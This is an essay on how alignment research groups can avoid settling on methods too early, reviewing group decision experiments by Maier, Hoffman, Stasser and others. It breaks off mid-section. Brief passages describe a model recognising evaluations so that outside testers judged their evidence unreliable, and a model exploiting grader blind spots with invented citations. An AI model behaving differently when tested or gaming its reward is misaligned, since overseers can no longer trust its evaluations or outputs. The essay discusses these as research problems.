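# How alignment research groups can avoid settling on solutions too early

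## What it means for a research group to settle too early

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, funds some of this work. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the goal as AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight and control. Some researchers run experiments on current chatbots. Others study what happens inside a model while it produces an answer, or borrow tools from mathematics and economics. Nobody yet knows which of these approaches will still work once AI systems do things that people cannot easily check, so research groups have to choose among them with little evidence. Groups that face a hard problem tend to propose answers at once, and they often stop looking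 once one answer gains support.

### Where the choosing happens

Research teams make the smallest and most frequent of these choices. A team has a few people, some computing time and a long list of things it might do. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* grew out of such a list. The company's Alignment Science team asked its members to describe open problems they thought important, then sorted the answers into broad categories. The team called the result a "tasting menu" and said it lacked the capacity to pursue many of the items itself. A team settles when it assigns people to one item, not when it draws up the list, because from then on it has to weigh every other item against work already under way.

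A workshop that writes a research agenda makes a larger choice, since funders and other teams may follow it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came from a two-day meeting in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Participants started from a draft the organisers sent them, which drew on the previous year's document, the International AI Safety Report (a review of the science that 29 governments back) and other recent lists of priorities. They commented on it over several rounds, in writing and in person, and the final text is meant to state "points of broad consensus". This is a sensible way for 100 people to work through a long document in two days, but a direction missing from the draft gets in only if some participant notices the gap and argues for it.

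Grantmakers choose among proposals that other people have written. AISI's Alignment Project, a fund with £27 million from governments, companies and charities, drew more than 800 applications in its first round. Staff assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then cut these to 60. AISI's *Our priority research areas* framed the call as two problems: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that do not try. Applicants could propose any method, provided they accepted that division. Rejected applicants may wait some time for another chance, because AISI had expected to reopen applications in summer 2026, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme that year as unlikely. The institute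 does expect to run other academic grants.

### Premature and justified agreement

A research group converges prematurely when it stops searching while untested alternatives still have a fair chance of being better and could be examined with reasonable effort. Convergence is justified when people agree because the evidence favours one answer so clearly that more searching would not be worth the effort.

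Suppose a team has picked method A for a project that will take a year. Its members think there is a one in five chance that method B, which nobody has tried, would do the same job in half the time, and they could find out with a two-week trial. The trial would save a little over five weeks on average (a fifth of 26), which is more than the two weeks it takes, so settling on method A without it would be premature. If the chance were one in fifty, the expected saving would fall to about half a week, and the team would be right to proceed with method A without the trial.

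Whether a group has settled too early depends on why it stopped, not on how long it took or whether its answer was right. A group can have good reason to settle in an afternoon if somebody has already run the decisive test, but it can also argue for months and then stop because everyone is tired. The psychologist Norman Maier, in *Assets and Liabilities in Group Problem Solving* (1967), described such "fatigue-type solutions", which members agree to merely to get out of the meeting. A group that stops this way has settled too early even if its answer turns out, by luck, to be right.

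Maier also complained that people confuse reaching agreement with finding the right answer, and he distinguished a decision's acceptance from its quality. He thought a mediocre solution that people support could work better than a good one they resist. This is true of a shift rota and probably true, up to a point, of a research agenda that depends on many laboratories' cooperation. It is not true of a technical method, because a team's support for a training procedure doesn't affect whether it makes a model honest.

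Whether there is too much agreement also depends on who agrees. In Maier's example of disease control, one researcher tries to make people immune to a germ, another tries to destroy the animal that carries it, and a third changes the environment so the germ dies before it reaches anyone. No one can say in advance which approach will work best, and undue persistence in any of them will stifle discovery. Each researcher may reasonably stick to one approach while the other two pursue theirs. If all three took up vaccines, the field would have a problem that none of them had caused alone. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, made much the same case for alignment in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, asking for "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".

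### Why the two are hard to tell apart

An engineer who picks the wrong bridge design finds out when a scale model fails under load. Alignment researchers often have no such test, or would have to wait years for the result. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody can safely put a very capable AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers instead rely on indirect evidence. They run honesty evaluations, read signals from inside the model, or study "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a flaw. Somebody then has to judge what the results show about the situation that couldn't be tested.

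Bowkis and colleagues count that judgement among the tasks that have no clear marking scheme and that people systematically get wrong. They also include steering a body of research, which involves judging whether the research is broad enough. This is a problem for the definition of premature convergence, because "a fair chance of being better" is the same kind of judgement. They argue for this rather than test it experimentally, and they are mainly concerned with research done by AI agents, but they say the same errors occur in human work.

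The stand-ins can also stop working, because some recent models can recognise a test and behave differently as a result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites the case of Claude 4.6. The model remarked so often on probably being under evaluation that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, decided its own tests could not give reliable evidence about the model's alignment. A team that had settled on a method because of good scores on such tests would have had no way of knowing how weak that evidence was.

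Additional results provide less assurance when they all depend on the same theory. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe, all based on one theory of how models behave. If each paper had a 30% chance of missing a real danger, and the ten were independent, the chance that all of them missed it would be about six in a million. But if there is a one in ten chance that the shared theory is wrong in a way that makes all ten papers miss the danger, the chance is at least one in ten, even though the group sees the same ten papers in agreement.

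Nineteenth-century physics settled too early on the aether, a medium that physicists thought light waves must travel through. Most physicists, including very able ones, accepted it, and the field abandoned it only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. The mistake did little harm because physicists kept experimenting and nothing terrible depended on the answer. In alignment, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, a developer might release a dangerous system before anyone caught the error.

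The difficulty varies with the kind of research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith separates work that people can check by experiment or formal proof from what he calls conceptual research, which is closer to philosophy and much harder to evaluate. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) studies work of the checkable kind, using ten known failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. A team working on one of those failures can learn whether its method improves the score without waiting for superhuman AI. But the paper describes its measures as only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and its experiments did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

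A group usually cannot tell from results whether it has settled too early, but it can look at how it came to agree. It can ask whether the agreement came before or after the evidence, whether members can name the best alternative they dropped and the test it failed, and whether the supporting results all depend on one assumption. Poor answers do not prove that the choice was wrong, but they suggest that the group stopped looking for some reason other than the evidence.

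### How the advice to wait reached AI

One piece of advice about settling too early reached people working on AI from industrial psychology, through a book and a blog. Maier, who worked at the University of Michigan, noticed that people quarrelling over solutions are often trying to solve different problems. He wanted a group to agree first on its goal, then on the obstacles, and only then to consider ways round them. He made the discussion leader responsible for enforcing this order, and reported that solutions were better and people accepted them more readily when leaders held back what he called the group's "solution-mindedness".

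In *Rational Choice in an Uncertain World* (1988), the psychologist Robyn Dawes passed on an unqualified rule that groups should propose no solutions "until the problem has been discussed as thoroughly as possible". His reason was that once people propose solutions, the group starts debating their merits, people grow attached to their own, and better ones never come up. He thought it was easy to show that the rule works when a problem has an objectively good solution, and described one of Maier's role-playing experiments about an assembly line. He had also used the rule with groups he led, especially on very tough problems, when people are quickest to offer answers. He thought it helped those groups, but admitted to having "no objective criterion" for saying so.

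*Hold Off On Proposing Solutions* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2007) reprinted Dawes's passage and applied it to artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, had met a surprising number of people who seemed to know how to build a general intelligence but not how to build a program that reads printed letters. He also wrote that most people, when asked how to make an AI good for the world, settled the whole matter within fifteen seconds. A reader who worked in AI objected to the first complaint, saying they had never met a colleague like that. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant people outside the field, since most people in it "know better", but he suspected that the instant answers about beneficial AI might come from people in the field too.

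Maier and Dawes were talking about what members say to each other. *Hold Off On Proposing Solutions* changes their advice by asking the individual to put off even thinking of an answer. It cites 24 people who faced a choice and gave their likelier option an average probability of 66%. Only one ended up choosing the other option, whereas about eight would have if the forecasts had been accurate. That is decent evidence that people make up their minds sooner than they realise, but it does not show that waiting leads to better decisions.

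Later posts on how to choose an alignment project link to the essay, as does a post of advice for newcomers to an alignment training programme, and reading groups were still working through it in the summer of 2026. By then the claim had become much broader. Maier's evidence came from groups with a leader and a problem of ordinary size, and Dawes could vouch objectively only for a set of exercises with a known good answer, which alignment lacks.

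### Three remedies that pull in different directions

In the nominal group technique (NGT), members write down ideas alone and then take turns listing them. The group discusses the ideas only after all of them are listed, and members then vote in private.

The Delphi method replaces a group meeting with repeated anonymous questionnaires. An organiser sends the panel a summary of everyone's answers between rounds, and members can revise their own.

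In structured problem formulation, a group weighs solutions only after deciding what the problem is, what would count as solving it, and what stands in the way. Maier's rule is the simplest form.

Maier's rule and the nominal group technique (NGT) give opposite instructions for the first ten minutes. Maier's rule forbids proposing solutions, while NGT has people write them down immediately and privately. Maier's rule guards against answering a question that nobody has understood yet, but a senior member can still talk everyone into one view of what the question is. NGT keeps the senior member quiet at the start, but it doesn't stop people from getting attached to the first idea they write down. Some approaches fall between the two. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay had just taken a course in TRIZ, a problem-solving method, where the teachers told students to write early solutions down, use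 them to learn more about the problem, and judge them later.

None of the three provides a missing measurement. Bowkis and colleagues mention Delphi as one way to improve human judgement of alignment work, but they expect such methods to fall short because human judgement is limited.

### A question to try them on

A hypothetical team trains a language model to be honest by having human graders reward answers that seem honest. Over some weeks, the scores climb. How can the team tell whether training has made the model honest or only made it look honest to its graders?

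The scores can't show which explanation is right, because they would rise under both. Anthropic compares the model to a student who is more intelligent than the teacher and learns to write what earns high marks, even when the student knows it is flawed. The team sees only R, the reward the graders give, and not R*, the reward they would give if they never made a mistake. Training pushes the model towards honesty where the two agree, but where they differ, a model that can predict the gap, R − R*, can earn reward by exploiting it. For example, if graders never look up references, a confident invented citation will earn more reward than an honest "I don't know".

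If you ask a room of alignment researchers about this, they will probably start proposing solutions within a minute or two. One might suggest a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity for signs of whether it takes a statement to be true. Another might want better graders, or trick questions whose answers the team knows and the graders don't. These proposals answer different questions, even though they sound like rival solutions. The probe is for finding out what the model believes, better graders would close the gap between R and R*, and the trick questions estimate how wide that gap is. A model can also be honest but mistaken, so the group has to decide whether it wants truthfulness or sincerity before it can compare the three.

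Some groups are already working on similar questions. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* describes a February 2026 meeting in San Francisco, where the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI brought together about 25 researchers to discuss how to detect and prevent deception by AI systems. The meeting was partly meant to find out where the field disagreed, including about what a good detection method should do. A grantmaker would face the same question when reviewing applications. If nine out of ten teams proposed probes, the grantmaker would have to work out whether they had each weighed the alternatives or had all taken the idea from the same paper.

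## Experiments on early proposals in group discussion

Researchers who start proposing probes and trick questions within a minute may still end up with a good plan. According to Maier, the trouble comes a little later, when one proposal has won so much approval that people stop looking for another. He and a fellow psychologist, L. R. Hoffman, studied this by counting the comments that members of small groups made about each idea.

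### Counting comments

Hoffman and Maier used groups of three or four people with no appointed leader. During discussion, members supported some solutions, criticised others, and sometimes just described an idea or explored how it would work. The researchers defined a solution's valence as the number of favourable comments about it minus the number of unfavourable ones. A solution with 20 favourable comments and 8 unfavourable ones has a valence of 12, however many neutral remarks people made about it.

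The first solution to reach a valence of 15 usually won. Maier, summarising a paper he and Hoffman published in 1964, wrote that this happened about 85% of the time, with everyone in the group satisfied, and that the quality of the solution made no difference. Better ideas that came up later had little chance of a real hearing. He thought that a group stops collecting ideas and starts deciding at 15, and that this threshold changes little with the kind of problem or the exact size of the group. In a group of four, 15 is slightly less than four net favourable comments per person, which a lively meeting could produce in about ten minutes.

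Suppose four members of the hypothetical honesty team meet to choose a way to test their model. One suggests a probe straight away. At minute 14, another suggests trick questions, which are the better plan because they would directly show how often the model gives a false answer without being caught.

| Minute | Proposal | Favourable comments so far | Unfavourable comments so far | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
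| 5 | Probe | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 12 | Probe | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 14 | Trick questions | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | Probe | 27 | 6 | 21 |
| 20 | Trick questions | 6 | 1 | 5 |

By minute 20, six of the seven comments on the trick questions have been favourable, a slightly higher share than the probe's 27 out of 33. But the team has barely discussed the trick questions, and it picks the probe.

The probe could also have had few supporters. If one member who specialises in probes made 12 of the 20 favourable comments in the first 12 minutes, the probe's valence would have been only 3 without them. Maier warned that a vocal minority can raise a solution's valence just by pushing it, and that skilled manipulators can use this to gain more than their share of influence.

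The 85% figure is less informative than it looks because Maier does not report in his summary how often a second solution also reached 15. If this was rare, the figure shows little more than that groups tend to choose the idea they have praised most.

### Whether praise causes the choice

If three of the four team members had walked in already wanting a probe, they would have praised it and then chosen it. A count of comments would have shown its valence rising before the decision, even though the comments changed nobody's mind. Or the team might have tacitly agreed by minute eight and praised the probe afterward just to be agreeable. In either case, valence would predict the choice without causing it. Maier's rule against proposing solutions aloud does less good if people have already made up their minds.

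Poole, McPhee and Seibold (1982), in *A Comparison of Normative And Interactional Explanations of Group Decision-Making*, compared two models of what best predicts a group's decision. In the first, a simple rule such as "the majority wins" turns members' preferences into a group choice. The second, their own, predicts the decision from how favourable and unfavourable comments are distributed among the members. They predicted that such rules would affect the decision only through the discussion, and their results largely agreed. They also mention finding support elsewhere for an adoption threshold like Maier and Hoffman's.

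Hoffman and Kleinman's later *Individual and Group in Group Problem Solving* (1994) tested several versions of the distribution model against the original group total in 42 groups. Both had some predictive power, but the group total consistently explained more. Hoffman was testing a model he had helped to invent.

*A valence-based account of group interaction and decision making* (2022), the most recent test of the model, reports less favorable results. Because people often bring solutions to a discussion, its version of the model predicts that comments will reflect individual opinions until a group solution emerges, and that group-level influences will then take over. The researchers used software to label supportive and opposing statements in data from four earlier studies. The model held "in some degree" for groups but failed for individuals. A count of these statements may therefore help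 forecast what a team will do, but it cannot explain why a particular member gave up a good idea.

Valence may both record preferences and shape them. *Technology Adoption by Groups* (Sarker, Valacich and Sarker, 2005) proposed a model in which members' earlier attitudes, the majority's opinion and the views of high-status people all feed into the group's valence, which then leads to a decision. In its invented example, a company team has to choose diagramming software. A senior director presses for one tool, but most members come to prefer another because they trust the consultant who recommends it. *An Alternative to Methodological Individualism* (Sarker and Valacich, 2010) tested a model of this kind against one based only on individuals, and the group-level model explained adoption better. Choosing software is fairly similar to a research team choosing a method.

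Discussion probably affects decisions beyond the preferences people bring to it. But these studies compare ways of predicting decisions from what people think and say, and a better predictor is not necessarily a cause. An experimenter could test for a causal effect directly by having an actor praise a randomly chosen solution and seeing whether groups adopt it more often. Experiments that control whether members hear one another's preferences come closer to such a test.

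### The assembly-line exercise

A more direct test of Maier's rule compares groups that follow it with groups that don't. *Hold Off On Proposing Solutions* reprints Dawes's description of the exercise. Three people play workers of differing ability who rotate among three jobs of differing difficulty. The most able worker, who is also the most dominant, likes rotating because it prevents boredom. The least able worker does the harder jobs badly and knows it, but goes along with the rotation. An efficiency expert has recommended that each worker instead stay in the job that fits their ability, which would raise output by 20%. A fourth person plays the foreman, and the four discuss what to do.

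Groups without the rule immediately start arguing about whether productivity matters more than autonomy and relief from boredom. Groups that have to discuss the problem first are much more likely to notice a third possibility, in which the two more capable workers swap jobs and the least capable one stays on the easiest job. This raises output by 19%. The two more capable workers still get variety, and the third no longer has to do work that is too hard.

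Dawes treats this as the better solution, although it yields slightly less output than the expert's plan, and most people would probably agree with him. But whoever designed the exercise built in both that answer and the trap, since the expert's recommendation is easy to treat as a yes-or-no choice. The title of a 1962 paper by Maier and his colleague A. R. Solem, *Improving Solutions by Turning Choice Situations into Problems*, is a good description of what the successful groups do.

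Alignment research groups could fall into a similar trap. For example, a manager might ask a team whether AI graders should replace its human ones, and the team might start arguing about cost against trustworthiness. If the team first looked at where the human graders go wrong, it might find that nearly all their mistakes involve unchecked citations. An AI system could then check the citations, and people could do the rest of the grading. The rule would help here because the team could have found this fact but hadn't looked for it. It would help less if no one knew how to recognise a grading mistake.

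The rule's benefit is hard to quantify, even for the assembly line. Dawes writes of a "much higher probability" but gives no percentages or number of groups. Maier cites the 1962 paper in support of delay, also without figures. Based on these two accounts, the success rate could have risen from 10% to 30% or from 30% to 90%. Dawes also doesn't mention whether groups with and without the rule talked for equally long. If the groups with the rule talked longer, the extra time may explain some of their advantage.

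### Asking for a second solution

In experiments published in 1960, Maier and Hoffman had groups with untrained leaders solve a problem, then asked the leaders to obtain a second solution. The second tended to be better than the first. Maier thought this was because one dominant person had usually shaped the first solution, and once that person had gotten their way, they stopped dominating and the others could think about the problem.

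Maier's explanation may be right, but more ordinary ones could also account for the result. The groups had more time, had already practised on the problem, and had to look further because they had already used the obvious answer. Maier's summary mentions no comparison groups that spent the same extra time improving their first answer, so we can't use it to separate these effects from the one he proposed.

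For a research team, the distinction may not matter much. After agreeing on the probe, the honesty team could spend another 20 minutes planning as if probes did not exist. This is easier to follow than Maier's rule, because nobody has to hold back an idea at the start, and it still works on a team that has already made up its mind. It also gives the team a real alternative to compare with its first choice. The comparison is the weak point. Maier's groups worked on problems for which someone could say which solution was better, whereas the honesty team could end up with two plausible plans and the same person arguing for the first one again.

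### Dominant members and appointed leaders

According to Maier, someone in most leaderless groups gains more than their share of influence by talking more, persuading better or wearing the others down, none of which is related to skill at solving problems. The best problem solver may do worse in the group than alone because the others don't listen. Maier and Solem found in 1952 that minority opinions in leaderless groups had little effect on the solution even when they were correct.

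Appointing a leader does not remove the difficulty. Hoffman and Maier found in 1967 that being appointed leader makes a person dominate the discussion, whatever their ability. When untrained leaders were also more stubborn than the other members, solutions tended to get worse. This is a problem for Maier's rule, which relies on a leader to enforce it. Even if the head of a lab tells the group to hold off on solutions, the head's own solution will be the hardest to oppose once it is proposed.

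Maier proposed that the leader should write contributions on a board without judging them, protect people with unpopular views, summarise, and stop thinking about solutions. Leaders may supply facts, but they should not promote the answer they think those facts support. He compared this leader to the nerve ring of a starfish, which coordinates the arms but does none of the walking. In an alignment team, the simplest way to approximate this is to have somebody with no stake in the outcome run the meeting, so that the head of the laboratory can argue like everyone else, though this does not remove the head's seniority.

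Maier also thought that leaders' attitudes to disagreement mattered. Leaders who saw dissenting members as troublemakers got fewer innovative solutions than those who saw them as people with ideas. According to Maier, when a group is still solving the problem, people make short speeches, try ideas out on one another and treat differences as interesting. Once members are selling solutions and trying to win the argument, a few people do most of the talking, and the rest either don't listen or listen only for something to refute. An observer could notice this shift without knowing which solution is best.

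Maier's work on fairness shows that people who make a decision themselves can find solutions their supervisors miss. If a work crew gets one new truck, a supervisor typically gives it to the driver who seems to need it most, and the others complain. Crews that decide for themselves tend to pass trucks along, so that several drivers get a better one. Maier reports that supervisors in the telephone industry never thought of this, while crews invariably did. But researchers' opinions don't determine whether a model is honest in the way that the drivers' opinions determined what would satisfy them.

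### When starting at once does better

Talking about the problem first takes time, which is sometimes wasted. In *Effects of Task Performance Strategies on Group Performance Effectiveness*, Hackman, Weiss and Brousseau (1974) asked 36 groups of four Yale students to assemble electrical components. Each group had 35 minutes to produce goods worth as much as possible. Every member had an order list with prices and quantities. The researchers had deliberately overpriced one component, a receptacle with a wire, so a group that noticed could earn money faster by making more of it.

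The researchers told a third of the groups to spend about five minutes discussing their goal, what they needed to know and how to work together. They told another third not to waste time on such talk, and gave the rest no instruction. In half of the groups, all four members had identical lists. In the other half, each member's list left out one component and the quantities varied, so nobody could see the whole order alone. The average value of the groups' output was as follows:

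| | Discuss first | Start at once | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members had different lists | $37.75 | $34.59 | $32.97 |
| Members had the same list | $32.42 | $38.70 | $31.64 |

Groups that planned first earned more than groups that started at once when members had different information, but less when members had the same information. Assuming the planning groups talked for exactly five minutes, those with different lists made about $1.26 per minute of assembly, against $0.99 for the groups that started at once. With identical lists, which made the task simpler, the rates were nearly equal, at $1.08 for the planning groups and $1.11 for the others. The planning groups earned less on this simpler task mostly because discussion used up a seventh of their time.

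The experiment was small, with each figure based on six groups. The reversal is significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test, which ignores differences in the opposite direction. Hackman and colleagues also delayed the start of work but not the proposals, since members could suggest a plan as soon as their five minutes of discussion began. The result supports discussing a task before starting it, but the experiment did not test Maier's ban.

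It does suggest when a ban on early proposals would be worth the trouble. If one member of the honesty team wrote the graders' instructions, another trained the model and a third has read hundreds of its answers, the team resembles the groups with different lists, and a ban could help. If the team has already chosen an evaluation and only needs to run it on ten models, it can start without a ban.

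Groups rarely hold such discussions on their own. In 100 transcripts that Hackman and Morris had analysed, three-person groups made 143 comments in total about how to approach the task, and 36 groups made none. In the assembly experiment, groups without the planning instruction hardly discussed strategy, even when it would have helped them. Groups that planned were also less comfortable. They reported 70 problems with the task or with each other, compared with 34 in the groups that started at once and 31 in those with no instruction, and they felt more confusion and conflict. Yet they rated the group's atmosphere higher, and more of their members felt they had played a leading part. A team leader who tries this should expect some friction and not take it as a reason to stop.

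### From exercises to research

These experiments were quite unlike a laboratory choosing a research direction. The assembly groups worked for 35 minutes, and the role-players were not risking their own jobs. Alignment researchers may have spent years on a method and have papers, grants and students that depend on it. They are probably more attached to their proposals than anyone in these experiments, which would strengthen the case for delay. But they also arrive with their minds made up, which would weaken the effect of any rule about the first half hour of a meeting. The threshold of 15 net favourable comments certainly does not transfer, because it comes from groups of three or four. In a workshop of 25 people, it would be less than one comment each.

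A greater difficulty is that testing the rule requires knowing which solution is better. Alignment researchers who try it on a question like the honesty team's will have only their impression of whether it helped, as Dawes did with his own groups.

Replications are also scarce. Other researchers have found some support for the valence model, though their results were mixed, as described above. For the rule itself, Maier cites only work by himself and Solem, and Dawes adds only the exercise and his own experience. Neither reports a failure of the rule, but with so few tests, this is weak evidence that it works.

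At least one technical group reportedly used something similar over a long period. A reader of *Hold Off On Proposing Solutions* pointed to X3J13, the committee that standardised the programming language Common Lisp. Kent Pitman, who was involved, credited another participant, Larry Masinter, with making the committee keep its descriptions of problems separate from its proposed solutions. There was no comparable committee that worked without this practice, so nobody can say how much it helped. But the committee wrote up every issue and the records are public, so outsiders can see what problem each proposal was supposed to solve. An alignment workshop could do the same by requiring participants to agree on a written statement of a problem before anyone proposes a solution to it.

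## Experiments in which each member holds part of the answer

Researchers can judge whether a group chose well only if they know what the best choice was. Psychologists therefore design exercises with a known best choice and divide the facts among the members so that none of them can identify it alone. They call this design a hidden profile. Garold Stasser and William Titus published the first such experiment in 1985, and other researchers have repeated it many times since.

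### A best answer that nobody can see alone

In *Quality of group decisions by board members*, Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021) gave a hidden profile task to 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, in groups of three. Each group had to choose a manager from three candidates. Each candidate had ten characteristics, all equally important according to the instructions.

| Candidate | What each member saw | What the group held in total |
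|---|---|---|
| A | 4 merits, 2 faults | 4 merits, 6 faults |
| B | 3 merits, 3 faults | 7 merits, 3 faults |
| C | 4 merits, 2 faults | 4 merits, 6 faults |

All three members saw the same four merits of A, but each saw a different two of A's six faults. The information about C was split the same way. For B, everyone saw all three faults and one of the merits, and each member saw two further merits that the others did not see. Any member who counted merits and faults before the meeting would rank B last. The members could find out that B was far ahead only by combining what they knew.

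Eight board members who read the complete profiles all picked B. When the facts were divided among the members, only 8 of the 42 groups that reached a decision picked B (19%), which is worse than choosing at random. In 35 groups, at least two members had privately favoured the same candidate beforehand, and 29 of those groups chose that candidate. The groups were still fairly confident, and the confident ones were no more likely to be right.

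Students do about as badly. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but 18% did when the facts were divided among members. A 2007 review cited by Coffeng and colleagues put the usual success rate between zero and 30%.

### What groups talk about

Facts that every member knows are more likely to come up in discussion, partly because more people can mention them, even if nobody is hiding anything. Suppose each of three members has a 40% chance of mentioning any particular fact they know. A fact that only one member knows then has a 40% chance of coming up. A fact that all three know has a 78% chance, because it stays out of the discussion only if all three leave it out (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 22%). Members can also vouch for a fact they share, and *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*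 (Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2010) cites evidence that this makes the fact seem more accurate and relevant.

Groups that bring out more of their members' unique facts tend to make better decisions. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) describes a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), which found a correlation of 0.56 between the proportion of unique facts a group brought out and the quality of its decision. The correlation was weaker, at 0.25, for the share of the discussion spent on unique facts. An earlier meta-analysis, by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch (2009), also linked sharing information, especially unique information, to team performance. Some of this may arise because careful groups both share more and reason better, so we can't tell from the correlations how much a careless group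 would gain by sharing more.

A separate meta-analysis of 45 effects from 20 publications confirmed that groups discuss shared facts more than unshared ones, but the difference was smaller than researchers had expected. It was even smaller when groups had few options or less than half an hour, and smaller in hidden profiles than in tasks where the options were equally good. Since groups usually fail hidden profiles, their preference for discussing shared facts probably doesn't fully explain why they fail.

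### Hearing preferences first

Hoffman and Maier counted favourable comments, but such counts cannot show whether praise changes a decision or only reflects what people already wanted. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, came closer to answering this by controlling who heard about other people's preferences.

In the first three of Nicholson and colleagues' four experiments, people worked alone from written material. Only some read invented reports of what their fellow group members wanted, but everyone then received all the facts the group supposedly held. They report that 61% of those who had read no preferences found the best candidate, against 28% of those who had. Reading preferences made people less likely to choose correctly even when one of the imaginary colleagues favoured the right candidate.

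The fourth experiment used real discussions. Jarrett (2010), in *Don’t start group discussions by sharing initial preferences*, reports that it involved 60 groups of three students. The groups' instructions differed only in order. Some groups told each other which candidate they preferred and then went through the facts, while others started with the facts. Among groups whose facts were divided among their members, 7% of those that began with preferences chose correctly, compared with 40% of those that began with facts.

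The researchers concluded that the harm arose because people who knew what the others wanted paid less attention to the facts that came afterwards. A memory test supported this. The researchers ruled out two other explanations, that people were just defending their own position and that the extra information had overloaded them.

This is better evidence for delay than Maier or Dawes had, because the experimenters decided which groups would hear preferences early. It doesn't quite test Maier's rule, though, because members had already formed preferences in private and could discuss the candidates from the start as long as they didn't say which one they wanted. The honesty team could do the equivalent by opening the meeting with "What have you seen in the model's answers?" and leaving "Should we build a probe?" until everyone has replied. Few groups do this unprompted. Mojzisch told Jarrett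 that 90% of group discussions start with an exchange of preferences.

Even with a 40% success rate, most groups failed, and telling people to hold back their preferences has not always improved decisions. *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups* (Klocke, 2007) reviews three earlier experiments in which groups were supposed to keep preferences out of the first part of the discussion. More facts came out in all three. Only two of the experiments measured decision quality, and one of those found no improvement.

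### Teams that turn to solutions early

Sohrab, Waller and Uitdewilligen (2023), in *Is Your Team Caught in the Solution Fixation Trap?*, studied 28 teams of MBA students on a simulated expedition up Mount Everest. Each student had different information, and an emergency meant that some climbers might not be able to go on. The teams could discuss the problem in whatever order they liked. The researchers watched videos of the discussions and recorded when each team was sharing information, working out solutions, confirming decisions or organising itself.

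In the weaker teams, one suggested solution tended to prompt several others, and some teams never went back to the facts. Waller describes this as "solution fixation" in *Researchers find surprising route to better team decision-making*, a news report on the study. Members of the strongest teams also suggested solutions early, but somebody would thank them, promise to come back to the idea and go on discussing the information. These teams took no longer overall. The research paper, *The temporal phase structure of team interaction under asymmetric information distribution* (2022), says more cautiously that the evidence suggests better teams can prolong a useful discussion of information without becoming fixated.

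Waller thinks managers can use this by steering people back to the facts when they keep proposing solutions. Managers might be right to try it, but the study does not show that it would work, because the researchers observed fixation and did not cause it. A team that has misread its information, or run out of things to say about it, may start proposing solutions because it is already confused. Its poor grasp of the problem would then be causing the fixation, and banning solutions would stop the proposals without improving the team's understanding. Or one capable member may have both kept the discussion orderly and worked out what to do, in which case the team would have done well whatever order it discussed things in.

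An experimenter could separate these explanations by randomly choosing which teams must put off solutions. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt did something similar with preferences, and their result makes it more plausible that early fixation causes some of the harm. But nobody can tell from the Everest teams how much of the harm it causes.

### Keeping a first preference

Members of a group may choose badly even after sharing every fact. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) had people read the record of a discussion that included all the facts. Most of those whose initial facts had been misleading still failed to choose the right candidate. The researchers attributed this to an "individual preference effect", in which people judge new facts by whether they fit the option they already favour. This need not be deliberate, since people may examine an unwelcome fact more closely and so find more wrong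 with it.

Faulmüller and colleagues tested this explanation without any discussion. Sixteen people read one member's list of facts, named a favourite candidate and then read the other two lists. Four of them (25%) chose the best candidate. Another eighteen people received all three lists at once, without naming a favourite first, and 78% chose the best candidate. Besides naming a favourite early, the first sixteen had seen their initial list labelled as their own information. People tend to trust their own information more, so the label may account for part of the gap.

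The researchers then asked how well three such people would do as a group if their discussion were perfect. Each has a 25% chance of seeing the right answer after hearing everything. If the group adopts the right answer whenever at least one member sees it, its chance of success is

1 − 0.75³ = 58%

so 42% of groups would fail, which is where the researchers get their estimate of almost half. If the group goes with the majority instead, at least two members have to be right, and the chance falls to

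3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ = 16%

The 16% figure is probably more realistic for alignment research, where someone with the right answer often can't prove it to the others. Real groups in the same experiment did even worse, with one success in 15, although the difference from 16% could easily be due to chance.

These estimates are rough because they rest on four successes among sixteen people. The true individual rate could plausibly be between about 7% and 52%, which would put the 58% estimate between 20% and 89%. The direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

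Klocke's own experiment also suggests that sharing more facts isn't enough. Klocke used jigsaw puzzles and an example about choosing a holiday to teach groups either to look for facts that only one member had or to avoid clinging to their first preferences. Both lessons got more facts into the discussion, and the second also made people fairer to facts they didn't like, but neither led to better decisions. Klocke tested only 30 groups across six conditions, so he could have missed a moderate improvement.

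If the individual preference effect is real, a team should gather its facts before anyone picks a favourite solution, even privately. The honesty team could circulate everyone's notes the day before a meeting and ask people to read them all before forming a preference. This would help most with a new question, because on an older one a researcher who has spent three years on probes, for example, will already have a preference before reading the notes.

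### Real and assigned disagreement

Bringing together people who disagreed did not help groups avoid a wrong answer in a 1985 experiment by Stasser and Titus. They gave some groups facts that split the members between two wrong candidates, and gave other groups facts that all favored the same wrong candidate. Only 12% of the split groups chose the right candidate, compared with 24% of the others.

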